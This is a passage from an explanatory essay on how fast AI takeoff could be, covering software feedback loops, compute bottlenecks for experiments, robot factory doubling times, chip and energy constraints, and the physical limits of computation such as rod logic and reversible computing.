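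For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points have to roughly double research effort in turn, so each point has to raise research productivity by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

The actual gain seems smaller. Anthropic's engineers reported in a 2026 survey that using Claude made them about four times as productive. In early 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, there was no conclusive evidence that AI helped engineers at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than that model, and a fourfold gain spread over 16 points is about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. In another survey, technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, which would be only 2% to 4%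 per point.

The 15% threshold is uncertain too. Some researchers think algorithmic efficiency has been rising tenfold a year rather than threefold, counting everything that goes into a model and not only its initial training. Changing only that figure in the formula lowers the threshold to about 7%, below the estimate of 9%. In METR's *Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), two members of the team call the calibration "very loose" and write that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

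The gain per point is also likely to rise, because better AI can do more of the work. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, describes an OpenAI chart on which the median researcher's daily spending on these agents rose from about $150 in June to roughly $600 in late August. A company would be unlikely to spend so much on agents that didn't help, though the spending doesn't prove that research went faster.

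So the September estimate and Forethought's are compatible. The loop could be too weak to sustain itself in 2026, when people still do much of the research, but strong enough once AI does all of it.

### Experiments also need chips

The main objection to a takeoff driven by software alone is that researchers have to train models to find out whether their ideas work, and that takes compute. Epoch AI estimated that about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and about 10% to the final training of its products. AIs doing the research would also run on chips, leaving fewer for experiments. Shulman's equation omits experiments and treats all the hardware as available to run researchers.

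How serious the problem is depends on how far thinking can replace experiments. Suppose that research effort is

R = L^(1/3) × E^(2/3)

where L is research labour and E is compute for experiments. (Researchers' pay has been about a third of the cost of developing leading models, by one estimate.) With a thousand times as much labour and the same number of chips, research effort would rise only tenfold. If labour and compute couldn't replace each other at all, like lorry drivers and lorries, it wouldn't rise at all. If clever researchers could predict the results of most experiments, it might rise several hundredfold. Cunningham and colleagues report that Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how well labour can replace compute in AI research, with inconclusive results.

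Better software lets the same chips run more experiments, which partly answers the objection. Davidson and Houlden's figure of 1.2 also refers to cognitive work alone, so it should already allow for some of the shortage. But experiments on small models are useful only if the results carry over to large ones, and research by Gundlach and colleagues suggests that they often don't. The researchers found that algorithmic progress has raised training efficiency by about 2.5 times a year for the largest models, but only 1.5 times for small ones.

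If better algorithms work mainly at large scale, a takeoff on a fixed number of chips could run out of useful discoveries. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme formula in which AI ability is

C = min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Suppose T is 100. Raising A from 50 to 100 doubles C from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising A from 100 to 1,000 does nothing until someone adds more compute. They also give a less discouraging explanation of the same evidence. Developers have had more chips every year, so they have looked for algorithms that work well with more chips. If their supply stopped growing, they might find different ones.

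Good training data could run short as well as compute. Some researchers attribute most algorithmic progress to better data, which AI may find harder to produce than better code. Other gains are limited by the hardware. If a routine already runs at half of a chip's theoretical speed, research can at most double its speed. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare AI agents to robots that help pick apples, and note that many people think the agents have so far taken only the low-hanging fruit. This would produce a spurt of progress that ended when the easy improvements ran out.

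Progress could also be narrow. AI can check within hours whether a change makes a program faster, so it may become extremely good at optimising code while improving slowly at work that is harder to check. The software loop could then accelerate without producing AI whose general ability far exceeds that of humans, and this would not be a takeoff in the sense used here.

### If software is enough

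If software alone can drive a takeoff, AI could improve quickly even if fast hardware improvement requires nanotechnology. Showing that takeoff must be slow would require a separate argument that software progress will run out early. The best candidate is that software progress depends on experiments, which need compute, but the evidence on this is inconclusive.

In one scenario that Forethought finds fairly plausible, AI makes its software at least a million times as efficient over several months. Forethought equates this gain to two jumps the size of the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The improved AI then speeds up hardware progress by finding ways to shorten the delays in making chips. Nanotechnology could be one of those ways, but it would then be a result of the takeoff rather than a precondition for it.

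In the other scenario, software gains slow down after about a thousandfold improvement. Getting much further then takes more compute, so progress has to wait for better chips or more fabs. The claim about nanotechnology matters most in this case, because the wait would depend on how quickly anyone could manufacture computers.

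## Could robot factories that build more factories replace nanotechnology?

Robot factories might replace nanotechnology in a takeoff that lasts several years, but probably not in one that lasts a year or less. The most careful estimates suggest that a fully automated economy could at first double its factories, machines and robots about once a year. At that rate, ten doublings would take about ten years. Some researchers think that doublings could eventually take only weeks, but much of their evidence comes from insects and rats, which grow differently from any factory.

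### From directed workers to robot factories

*The Industrial Explosion*, a rough research note that Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar published in 2025, describes three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers. Workers might wear phones with cameras and microphones so that AI could watch their work and advise them in real time. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this stage could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. They multiply a factor of two for more productive workers, three for better-run firms, and two for office workers who move to manual jobs.

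Chip production would gain much less, because better advice to technicians doesn't make a lithography machine print ten times as many wafers. The last factor of two is also doubtful. As a commenter pointed out, manual workers already far outnumber office workers worldwide, so moving every office worker into manual work wouldn't double the manual workforce.

In the second stage, robots replace the human workers. A network of factories together produces all the machines and parts it contains, so no single robot needs to be able to copy itself. If the network includes fabs, this completes the chip production loop.

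Davidson and Hadshar place nanotechnology third. They expect large machines to reach a limit on how fast they can build things, after which smaller machines would be faster. One reason is that a small object has more surface area relative to its volume, so it can take in materials faster for its weight.

### How long the first doubling would take

The first of Davidson and Hadshar's two rough estimates compares what factories produce with what they cost. In 2022, US manufacturing added about $2.60 of value for every $5.40 of physical capital it used. If all of that value took the form of new factories and machines, the capital stock would double in about two years. They think better management by AI could cut this time by a factor of two to four, to a year or less.

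The second estimate is based on how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night, and twice as well as an average person, would do about $240,000 worth of work a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But Davidson and Hadshar think that having to build new robot factories, and unusually quickly, raises the doubling time to one or two years. Cheaper labour in making the robots then brings it back to about one year.

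Both estimates reach a year only after large corrections that are mostly guesses. The note also isn't entirely consistent, since its appendix concludes that the first doublings would probably take "a few years". Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each had periods of doubling about every two years.

Binder (2026), in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, uses much more detailed data. US government tables record what each of 398 industries buys from the others, and other records show how much equipment each needs and how quickly it wears out. If nobody consumes anything and all output goes into growth, then

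x = Ax + Dx + gBx

where x lists the output of every industry, A gives the materials and parts they use up, D the replacements for worn-out equipment, and B the equipment they need for each unit of output. The growth rate is g, and the doubling time is ln 2 ÷ g. Binder looks for the mix of industries that makes g as large as possible. The table shows how the doubling time changes as he adds more realistic assumptions.

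| Assumptions, each added to those above | Plants run day and night with normal stoppages | Plants never stop |
|---|---|---|
| Labour costs nothing | 10 months | 6 months |
| Robots and computers cost money | 11 months | 7 months |
| Mining and energy become more expensive | 12 months | 7 months |
| Building and installation take time | 14 months | 9 months |
| People consume part of the output | 26 months | 15 months |

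A similar calculation for other rich countries gives comparable results, so the answer isn't peculiar to the United States. Binder also assumes that production methods stay as they were in 2017. A later part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* allows for methods better suited to robots and estimates doubling times of four to eight months.

These are the fastest possible rates for an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too little machinery to grow that fast. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double after full automation, and another two to double again. So an economy that could eventually double every year would take longer than that at first.

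### Learning by making more

The argument for faster doublings relies on Wright's law, the observation that a product's cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. If robots cost half as much to make, the same factories can make twice as many, so the number of robots grows twice as fast.

*The Industrial Explosion* collects estimates of how many doublings of production it takes to halve the cost. They range from 1 to 2.5 for hardware industries and from 2 to 10 for energy, with about 3 for the economy as a whole. Computer chips needed only 0.2, which Davidson and Hadshar regard as an outlier. Their only figure for robots is 1, from the investment firm ARK Invest, which doesn't provide its raw data. Davidson and Hadshar settle on a range of 1 to 5.

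If it takes d doublings to halve the cost, each doubling takes 2^(−1/d) times as long as the one before. The next table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

| Doublings needed to halve the cost (d) | Time for ten doublings | Time for the tenth alone | Time until doublings take a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost never falls | 10 years | 1 year | Never |
| 5 | 5.8 years | 3.4 months | 7.6 years |
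| 3 | 4.4 years | 6 to 7 weeks | 4.8 years |
| 1 | 2 years | 17 hours | 2 years |

The last row is implausible because no one can build a factory in 17 hours. Wright's law describes costs, and a cheaper factory may take just as long to build. Construction time matters little when an economy doubles every ten years, but six months of construction would prevent anything close to weekly doubling.

Davidson and Hadshar also check whether robot production would reach the Earth's energy limits first. Five percent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth could power 100 trillion humanoid robots if each used about 100 watts, as much as a human body. Companies had made fewer than 100,000 by 2025, so the number could grow a billionfold, or double about thirty times. With d = 3, the doubling time would fall to a few hours.

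But this counts only humanoid robots, which would need mines, power stations and factories to make more of themselves. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that these could slow growth. They also estimate that world energy use could grow by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. If all of industry grew from its present size in step with its energy use, it could double only ten to thirteen times. The doubling time would then fall from a year to between two and five weeks with d = 3, or to two or three months with d = 5.

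A commenter argued that superhuman AI would learn more from each robot than people do. One of the note's authors replied that if it learned ten times as much, the robot population would reach any given doubling time at a tenth of the size. That is a large gain, equal to about three doublings of the number of robots, but it happens only once.

The other evidence for very short doubling times is biological. Rat populations can double in about six weeks, and fruit fly populations even faster. But if machines could match them only by assembling molecules as cells do, doublings that fast would belong to the third stage, and robot factories could not replace nanotechnology at that speed. In the podcast conversation *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for weekly doublings and the limits that natural resources might impose. They still treat atomically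 precise manufacturing as a separate phase after self-copying robots.

### A thousandfold increase in chip output

Multiplying chip output by a thousand requires about ten doublings, which would take about ten years at one doubling a year but only about ten weeks at one a week.

Robot factories that double chip output every year would add almost nothing in a takeoff that lasts weeks. In a one-year takeoff, they would double output once, while effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year without them. In a four-year takeoff, they would raise output sixteenfold, and learning could raise this to roughly 190-fold with d = 3. Yearly doublings are therefore fast only if a "fast" takeoff can last several years, and a thousandfold gain within that time depends on learning.

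Weekly doublings would be fast enough for a takeoff lasting a year, and nearly fast enough for one lasting weeks. But if d = 3, industry needs almost five years of slower doublings to reach that speed, so weekly doublings could help a short takeoff only if robots had been multiplying for years before it began.

All of these periods start when robots can do the physical work, which may be well after AI can do the thinking. Davidson and Hadshar expect physical work to be harder to automate, partly because data about it is expensive to collect. A takeoff driven by software could therefore end before the first robot factory builds a copy of itself.

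### What counts as a robot

*The Industrial Explosion* uses "robot" to mean several things. Its doubling time covers robots and other machines that do physical work, while its sunlight calculation covers only humanoids. Its statement that the world's robots last doubled in six years refers to industrial robots, which are mostly mechanical arms fixed to factory floors.

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR, 2026) counted 5 million industrial robots in use in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier. At that rate, the number doubles in eight years. Factories installed more than 600,000 new robots in 2025, up 11%. They installed 542,000 in 2024, more than twice as many as ten years before, according to IFR's *Global Robot Demand in Factories Doubles Over 10 Years* (2025). About 54% of new industrial robots go to China, according to IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy*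 (2026).

Sales of mobile robots are growing faster. Companies shipped almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, up 24%, and nearly half of them moved goods. Humanoids are still rare, with production somewhere in the thousands or tens of thousands a year, but they are already fairly cheap. Binder notes that the Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized model for about $13,500 and that Tesla reportedly aims to sell a full-sized one for $20,000.

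Doubling the stock of industrial robots every year would mean growing it about eight times as fast as now. Today's slower growth isn't strong evidence against yearly doubling, because factories buy few robots when robots can do few jobs. Demand would rise enormously if AI could suddenly operate robots as well as a skilled worker. But a forecast of yearly doubling depends on robots nobody has yet, rather than on the current trend continuing.

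The number of robots may not matter very much, because most of the effort goes into producing buildings, steel and machine tools. In the fastest-growing economy that Binder finds, making robots accounts for only 1.4% of output, compared with 19.5% for construction and 17.1% for machinery. At today's working hours, the economy's doubling time rises from 1.2 years to 2.1 if robots and the computers that control them cost ten times as much as he assumes.

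### Whether fabs can grow as fast as steel mills

An average over all of industry could hide a serious problem with chips. *The AI Industrial Explosion* doesn't model fabs separately. It assigns each industry the amount of equipment typical of a broader group and assumes that all buildings take equally long to construct, so it treats a fab much like any other electronics factory.

A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* thought advanced chips could plausibly be the main bottleneck to doubling everything else. Binder doubted it, because chipmaking is a small part of the economy and an industry with long lead times can compensate by expanding production. He admitted that he hadn't studied this in detail and that a chip bottleneck could be hidden inside a larger sector.

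His argument about lead times is sound once growth is under way. Suppose the economy doubles every year and a fab takes three years to build. The economy grows eightfold during construction, so builders must start eight times as much new capacity each year as they finish. A rich enough economy could afford that many unfinished fabs. Binder's figures support this. The economy would still double every eighteen months if buildings came into use two years after the average payment for them, and equipment after six months. Since builders spread their spending over a whole project, an average wait of two years corresponds to about four years of construction.

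Starting the process is harder. Chipmakers can't open many more advanced fabs until ASML makes more EUV machines, and ASML can't make those until Zeiss makes more optics. Suppose Zeiss needed a year to expand, ASML another year, and a chipmaker fourteen months to build a fab and bring it to full production, as in the optimistic schedule above. The first large increase in advanced chips would then arrive after more than three years. Later increases could come faster, because all three companies would keep expanding at the same time.

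One way around this is to make older kinds of chips, which don't need EUV. Another commenter thought their production could grow quickly even if EUV production could not. But older chips use more electricity for the same calculation, so power stations might become the bottleneck instead.

Electronics makes up about 1% of US output, so chipmakers could grow much faster than the economy for a while by taking resources from other industries. Better chip designs might also reduce the growth needed. If they made each chip ten times as powerful, a thousandfold gain in computing power would require only a hundredfold increase in production, or fewer than seven doublings.

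### Materials and energy

Limited metal supplies are a weaker objection to robot factories that build more factories than they may seem. *The AI Industrial Explosion* reports that iron, aluminium and manganese are plentiful. Copper is more of a problem, because the average ore now contains about 0.5% copper, compared with 2% in 1900. In an economy ten times as large, mining each tonne of copper would need about 3.3 times as much equipment. But aluminium can replace copper in most electrical uses, and mining is only a small part of the economy.

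Oil is different because about half of all recoverable oil is already gone, and the rest could not supply the construction of an economy five times as large by present methods. Switching to electricity would avoid this limit, but at today's costs for solar panels and batteries the economy would take nearly two years to double. In Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?*, a conversation with the researcher Fin Moorhouse, Binder says he thinks that scarce materials are not a hard barrier and that cheap, disposable infrastructure would suit a fast-growing economy. A building that lasts fifty years isn't worth much more than one that lasts five if the economy will be thirty times as large after five years.

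These estimates stop at an economy ten times the present size, just over three doublings, so they are not a reliable guide to ten doublings. Binder expects new technology to change production completely after the first few doublings.

A thousandfold increase in AI chips would strain electricity supplies far more than metal supplies. The equivalent of 16 million H100s was running at the end of 2025. A thousand times as many, at 700 watts each, would use about 11 terawatts, roughly three times what the world now generates. If world generation followed Binder's schedule for the United States, it would quadruple in about six years, which would be just enough if all the extra power went to AI. More efficient chips would reduce the electricity needed.

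A solar-powered factory also can't double faster than its panels produce the energy needed to make more panels, as a commenter on *The Industrial Explosion* explained. For present panels, this takes on the order of a year. Another commenter correctly replied that physics allows faster doubling, since duckweed also runs on sunlight and can double in days. But duckweed is another organism that builds itself from molecules.

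### Robots that break down

The yearly doubling assumes robots that can do every physical job. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a discussion in the magazine *Asterisk*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree about when such robots will exist. They use a demanding test, which is whether AI systems could keep their power stations and fabs running, and build more, if every human died. Cotra, who works at METR, thinks this will more likely than not be possible within ten years. Lee, a journalist who has covered self-driving cars and delivery robots, gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years, and his median estimate is fifty years.

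Cotra thinks that today's humanoids are mostly useless because their control software is poor, which better AI would fix. Lee thinks their bodies are inadequate too. A human hand has many touch sensors and can pick up a fragile object without crushing it. Binder is closer to Cotra. He points out that people have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and that amputees have farmed and welded with simple metal hooks. If people can do this much with crude hands, better AI should make even mediocre robots useful.

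That doesn't answer Lee's other objection, which is about reliability. He describes a prototype that costs a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on a battery, and needs repairs after a few days. Robots like that would spend much of their time repairing one another. If every robot wore out within a year, factories that wanted to double the total in that year would have to build two robots for each one they added. Lee expects it to take ten to twenty years to get from a good prototype to at least 100 million cheap, reliable robots.

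He also doubts that AI would know enough. He thinks that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared but left behind the machines and textbooks, it might take the rest of humanity decades to restart the fabs, because so much of the knowledge is unwritten. Cotra answers that companies have a strong incentive to train AI on that knowledge while the experts are still there. Very capable AI might also rediscover it by trial and error, though this is slow in a fab.

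Fast hardware growth doesn't require robots to do every job, because people could keep doing the ones that are hardest to automate. Binder calculates that if humans still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers. Lee expects machines to take over 95% to 99% of the work in many jobs, which by the same reasoning allows growth of 20 to 100 times. For a thousandfold increase across all of industry, people could do no more than one task in a thousand. Chip production alone could grow that much with less automation, because workers could move into chipmaking from other industries.

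### Engineered organisms

Living things could offer a middle route between robots and nanotechnology. A commenter on *The Industrial Explosion* proposed that AI might design organisms that multiply as quickly as fruit flies and then merge into large biological robots. The commenter compared this to metamorphosis, in which an insect rebuilds its body. Going from 1,000 one-milligram flies to 10 billion 100-kilogram robots would require a 10^15-fold increase in mass, or about fifty doublings. If each doubling took two days, the growth would take 100 days. Merging would add some weeks, and the organisms could then build mines and fabs.

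We know organisms are physically possible, which is a clear advantage over nanofactories. They also don't depend on a worldwide supply chain. But 10 billion robots of this size would weigh a billion tonnes, about twice as much as all living humans, and would need an enormous amount of food while they grew.

Another commenter replied that designing such creatures would take a mastery of biology that nobody has and that only a vastly superhuman AI could acquire. Once such an AI existed, the commenter argued, the question of how to speed up industry would hardly matter. The proposer thought that accurate simulations of chemistry and biology might be enough even for AI close to human level. The critic answered that nobody could build those simulations without already having that understanding of biology.

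One of the note's authors objected that metamorphosis changes one animal, and that there is no known case of millions of animals combining into a larger one. The author added that bigger and more complicated organisms generally reproduce more slowly, and that it is unclear how the creatures would take instructions from AI. The author still accepted that small-scale biotechnology might arrive before robot factories.

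If the proposal worked, it would be a counterexample to the strict claim that nanotechnology is necessary, because cells don't place molecules according to an engineer's plan of the finished product. It would do less to speed up hardware improvement, because ten billion obedient workers would still have to build fabs, wait for the machines that go inside them, and spend months processing wafers. The proposer's most ambitious suggestion avoids this by growing the computers, but that would require biological hardware that can run AI, a much bigger step than breeding a workforce.

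## How much faster could computers get within physical limits?

Ordinary transistor chips could probably become a few hundred times as energy-efficient as they are now. The molecular computer Drexler designed in *Nanosystems* would do about a thousand times as much calculation per joule as a present AI chip, and physics seems to allow several million times as much. Some people doubt that nanotechnology could improve much on ordinary chips, because they think chips are already near their practical limits. Even if they are right, nanotechnology might provide far more chips.

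### Where the energy goes

Almost all the electricity that enters a chip turns into heat. Nvidia's H100 uses 700 watts on 814 square millimetres of silicon, so a cooling system has to remove about 86 watts from each square centimetre. Designers therefore can't add many more transistors, or run them much faster, unless each operation uses less energy. This is why estimates of physical limits are usually given in operations per joule.

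Arithmetic uses only part of a chip's energy. Sending bits also takes energy, because the chip must charge a wire to a set voltage, and a longer wire takes more charge. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) gives rough energy figures for present chips, which use CMOS, the standard kind of transistor circuit. The last column below compares these figures with the Landauer limit, the least heat that erasing one bit can release.

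| Step | Energy in joules | Multiple of the Landauer limit |
|---|---|---|
| Switching a logic gate | 10^−16 to 10^−13 | 35,000 to 35 million |
| One 16-bit calculation | 1.5 × 10^−13 | 50 million |
| Sending a bit across a chip | 6 × 10^−13 | 200 million |
| Reading a bit from DRAM | 5 × 10^−12 | 1.7 billion |

Fetching a 16-bit number from memory takes about 500 times as much energy as calculating with it. AI chips spread that energy over many calculations by reusing each number they fetch.

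Errors also limit how little energy a chip can use to store a bit. Heat makes electrons jostle, which can flip a bit stored with too little energy. Lower voltages save energy but make such errors more likely.

The distance signals have to travel limits how fast a computer can run. The H100 runs at 1.83 billion cycles a second, and light travels only 16 centimetres in one cycle. Signals would take longer to cross a much larger chip.

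### The Landauer limit at room temperature

The limit follows from the second law of thermodynamics. A bit can be in either of two states. Erasing it puts it into one particular state whatever it held before, which lowers its entropy by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings have to gain at least as much. Heat Q flowing into surroundings at temperature T raises their entropy by Q/T, and so

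Q ≥ kT ln 2

At 300 kelvin, or 27°C, this is

1.38 × 10^−23 × 300 × 0.693 = 2.9 × 10^−21 joules

Nvidia's B200 uses about 2.2 × 10^−13 joules for each 8-bit calculation, which is 77 million times the Landauer limit.

This doesn't mean that chips could become 77 million times as efficient. The limit covers only the erasure of one bit. A calculation involves more than that, and the B200's figure also includes wires, memory and control circuits.

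Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) makes the comparison fairer by estimating how many bits a calculation has to erase. An 8-bit multiplication takes in two 8-bit numbers and produces one, so it erases about eight bits, which Forethought rounds up to ten to allow for intermediate steps. That gives a ceiling of about 3 × 10^19 calculations per joule, roughly three million times today's figure of about 10^13. Forethought describes the ceiling as a ballpark figure, and nobody knows how to build a general-purpose computer that comes close to it.

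Cooling the chip doesn't help. It lowers kT ln 2, but even a perfect refrigerator uses at least as much energy as the chip saves.

### The room left in ordinary transistors

Ho and his co-authors asked how far chips could improve without a change of technology. They add the energy of switching transistors to the energy of charging wires:

E = Q × N + c × L × N × V²

Here E is the energy of one 4-bit calculation, Q is the heat from one transistor switch, and N is the number of switches in the calculation. Each switch charges one wire. The wires have average length L and capacitance c per metre, and V is the voltage. Every quantity is uncertain, so Ho and colleagues gave each a range of possible values and drew from these ranges at random many times. For instance, they assumed that a calculation takes between 30 and 3,000 switches, and that the voltage could fall from about 0.7 volts now to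 between 0.1 and 0.6 volts.

The energy spent on wires is proportional to the square of the voltage, so going from 0.7 to 0.1 volts would cut it 49-fold. Lowering capacitance is less promising, since industry reports from 2007 to 2022 show almost no improvement in it.

The central estimate is 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit calculations per joule. Dividing by 16 makes this comparable with the H100's 16-bit performance, because the energy of a multiplication grows roughly with the square of the number of bits. This puts the limit at 207 times the H100's efficiency. The estimate is uncertain by about a factor of five either way, so the true figure could easily be 40 or 1,000 times.

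The B200 is already about 60% more efficient than the H100, which leaves room for a further gain of about 130-fold. At 4-bit precision, the remaining gain is about 520-fold, because halving the length of the numbers only doubles the B200's speed, whereas in theory it should cut the energy needed fourfold. At the recent pace of one doubling every 2.7 years, the full 207-fold gain over the H100 would take about 21 years. AI might find the designs sooner, but fabs would still have to manufacture each generation.

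The estimate covers only chips that work much as they do now, so it isn't a limit on what nanotechnology could build. It excludes optical signals, analogue computing, circuits that calculate inside memory, and engineered nanomaterials such as carbon nanotubes. It also assumes that a chip loses nearly all the energy stored in its transistors and wires each time they switch.

Forethought's estimate that chips could improve about a hundredfold within the current paradigm comes from the same research, rounded down from 200, so the agreement between the two figures isn't extra evidence.

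Some laboratories are working on ways around these limits. In 2025 researchers at Fudan University described a processor with about 5,900 transistors made of molybdenum disulfide, a semiconductor three atoms thick. The H100 has 80 billion transistors, so this is a very early result. Later that year a group led by Stanford presented a chip, made in a commercial fab, that stacks memory and logic in thin layers to shorten the wires between them. In early tests it performed about four times as well as comparable flat chips. One drawback of stacking is that heat from the inner layers has to escape through the outer ones.

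### Computing with sliding rods

Drexler's design calculates with moving molecular rods instead of electricity, a method called rod logic. *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, a reference book by Robert Freitas, explains that a rod with a knob crosses another knobbed rod at a right angle. The first rod's position determines whether the second can slide. If a rod that has moved stands for 1 and one that hasn't stands for 0, enough crossings can carry out any calculation.

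Drexler derived the performance from the size of the parts and the heat they would give off. According to *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, a logic gate would occupy about 16 cubic nanometres and a register, which stores data, about 40. *Energy dissipation per gate operation of 10**-24 joules* (Merkle, 1989) puts the heat from one gate operation in Drexler's proposal at about 10^−21 joules. This is below the Landauer limit, which applies only to erasing data. A rod that slides forward and back erases nothing, so the limit doesn't apply until the computer clears a register.

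*Nanomedicine, Volume I* gives a figure of 10^16 instructions per joule for a whole processor running at about a billion cycles a second. Each instruction would therefore use about 10^−16 joules, as much energy as 100,000 gate operations at Merkle's figure.

The table compares these claims with the other estimates. Only large differences mean much, because the units differ. An instruction in a general-purpose processor is not equivalent to a 4-bit or 8-bit multiplication in an AI chip.

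| Computer | Operations per joule | Multiple of today's 10^13 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transistors at Ho and colleagues' central ceiling | 4.7 × 10^15 | 470 |
| Drexler's rod logic | 10^16 | 1,000 |
| Forethought's ceiling for computers that erase bits | 3 × 10^19 | 3 million |

By this measure, rod logic is only about twice as good as the best that ordinary transistors might achieve. But it might do much better if designers built it specifically for AI. If a 4-bit calculation needed 30 to 3,000 gate operations, as Ho and colleagues assume for transistors, rod logic could do 30 to 3,000 times as many calculations per joule as the table shows. This estimate leaves out the energy needed to move data, so the real gain would be smaller.

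A solid block of rod logic running at full speed would produce about 10^12 watts of heat per cubic metre, or a megawatt per cubic centimetre. A layer less than a thousandth of a millimetre thick would give off as much heat as an H100 chip of the same area. A rod logic computer could therefore be extremely small only if it ran very slowly or had extraordinary cooling.

By the same figures, the cubic centimetre of nanocomputer that a commenter asked Yudkowsky about could carry out about 10^22 instructions a second. All the AI chips running at the end of 2025 could do about 3 × 10^22 calculations a second at 8-bit precision, so a few cubic centimetres of nanocomputer would roughly match them, while using about 3 megawatts instead of 11,000. Nobody has built even a small working version of this computer, and it is unclear whether anyone could.

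Rod logic's clock would be slightly slower than the H100's, so its advantage would come from doing more calculations in parallel. It could run many more copies of an AI, but a single copy would think faster only if its work could be split across processors or its main delay was moving data. A large number of processors would therefore not be enough on its own to produce the researchers in *Total Nano Domination*, who think 10,000 times as fast as humans.

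### Avoiding erasure

Reversible computing avoids erasing bits, so in principle it can use less energy per operation than the Landauer limit. Most logic gates erase information. For example, an AND gate outputs 0 for three different inputs, so the input can't be recovered from that output. A reversible computer keeps enough information to run each step backwards. Once it has copied out the answer, it undoes the intermediate steps instead of erasing their results.

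The hardware also has to recover energy instead of wasting it. A normal chip connects a wire straight to the power supply, which wastes about as much energy as the wire stores. Raising the voltage gradually wastes less, and lowering it gradually lets the stored energy flow back. If the change takes ten times as long, the loss is roughly a tenth as large.

Reversible computers save energy by running more slowly. At a tenth of the speed, a reversible computer would need ten times as many parts to do the same work, but would use about a tenth of the power. For rod logic, Merkle suggested that nearly reversible operation with a slower clock could cut the energy per instruction at least a hundredfold. The energy savings would justify the extra parts if nanotechnology made them very cheap, but not at current chip prices.

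Merkle also described a reversible superconducting device, proposed by the physicist Konstantin Likharev, that would use 10^−24 joules per operation at 4 kelvin. Powering an ideal refrigerator would raise the total to about 7.5 × 10^−23 joules, still about one-fortieth of the Landauer limit at room temperature. Real refrigerators are much less efficient and could eliminate this advantage.

Experts disagree about how promising reversible computing is. Frank (2003), an engineer who has spent much of his career on it, projected that by mid-century it would make computers thousands of times as cost-effective for most demanding work. The physicist David Wolpert told Open Philanthropy (*A conversation with Professor David Wolpert*, 2020) that statistical physicists regard logically reversible computing as a "non-starter", and he thought other costs would wipe out the savings. In 2025 Vaire Computing,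 a start-up that Frank had joined, tested a chip that recovers some of the energy its circuits use. The test showed that partial recovery works in silicon, but the chip is far from being a competitive AI chip.

Forethought mentions reversible computing as a way to exceed its ceiling but assigns no number to it. Ho and colleagues leave it out entirely.

### Cannell's case that little room remains

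In 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that the brain computes about half a million times less efficiently than the thermodynamic limit allows. He took this as evidence that much better thinking machines are possible. Cannell, a programmer who has studied neuroscience and GPUs (the chips most AI runs on), replied in 2023. *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* argues that brains and chips are both close to the practical limit of efficiency, so nanotechnology could not provide an enormous gain.

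His earlier essay, *Brain Efficiency*, explains why this matters for takeoff. If brains were a million times less efficient than the practical limit, hardware could improve another millionfold after AI matched the brain. This would take about two decades at recent rates, and AI might make it much faster. But if brains are already near the limit, matching them takes most of the possible improvement, and a hardware-driven takeoff would soon reach that limit.

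Cannell first argues that the Landauer limit is useless as a practical target because a bit stored with so little energy would be wrong almost half the time. At 0.1 electronvolts, about five times the limit, errors would still occur about 1% of the time. At one electronvolt, about fifty times the limit, a whole GPU would make about two errors a month.

He then treats a wire as a row of tiles, each about a nanometre long. Passing a bit from one tile to the next takes the same 0.1 to 1 electronvolts, so sending it one millimetre requires at least 10 to 100 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10^−15 joules). Real chips use about this much energy, which he sees as support for his model.

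He concluded that the GPUs of 2021 were within a factor of 10 to 100 of their practical limits. Their transistors used a few hundred electrons per switch, and the theoretical minimum is one, but the wires would offset part of any saving. He thought a chip with 10,000 times as many transistors would overheat, even if manufacturers could make one.

Cannell also thought that the brain has a better layout than a GPU, because synapses store information where they use it. A GPU running a brain-sized neural network would have to read about 10^15 bits from memory at every step. By his estimate, moving them three centimetres a hundred times a second would take 300 kilowatts, whereas the brain uses about 10 watts. This comparison assumes that the GPU runs one copy of the network at a time. If it runs many at once, it can use each number it reads for all of them, which reduces the energy needed per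 copy.

### The replies

In *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023), LessWrong user DaemonicSigil replied to Cannell that storing a bit reliably does take much more energy than the Landauer limit, but physics doesn't require a computer to lose that energy as heat. The computer could recover most of it, as a reversible computer would. There is also no minimum energy for moving a bit. For example, a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy.

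Cannell replied that he had meant only conventional computers, which throw the energy away. He doubted that reversible computers would ever be practical at room temperature, but agreed that he should be more careful to write "limits for conventional computation".

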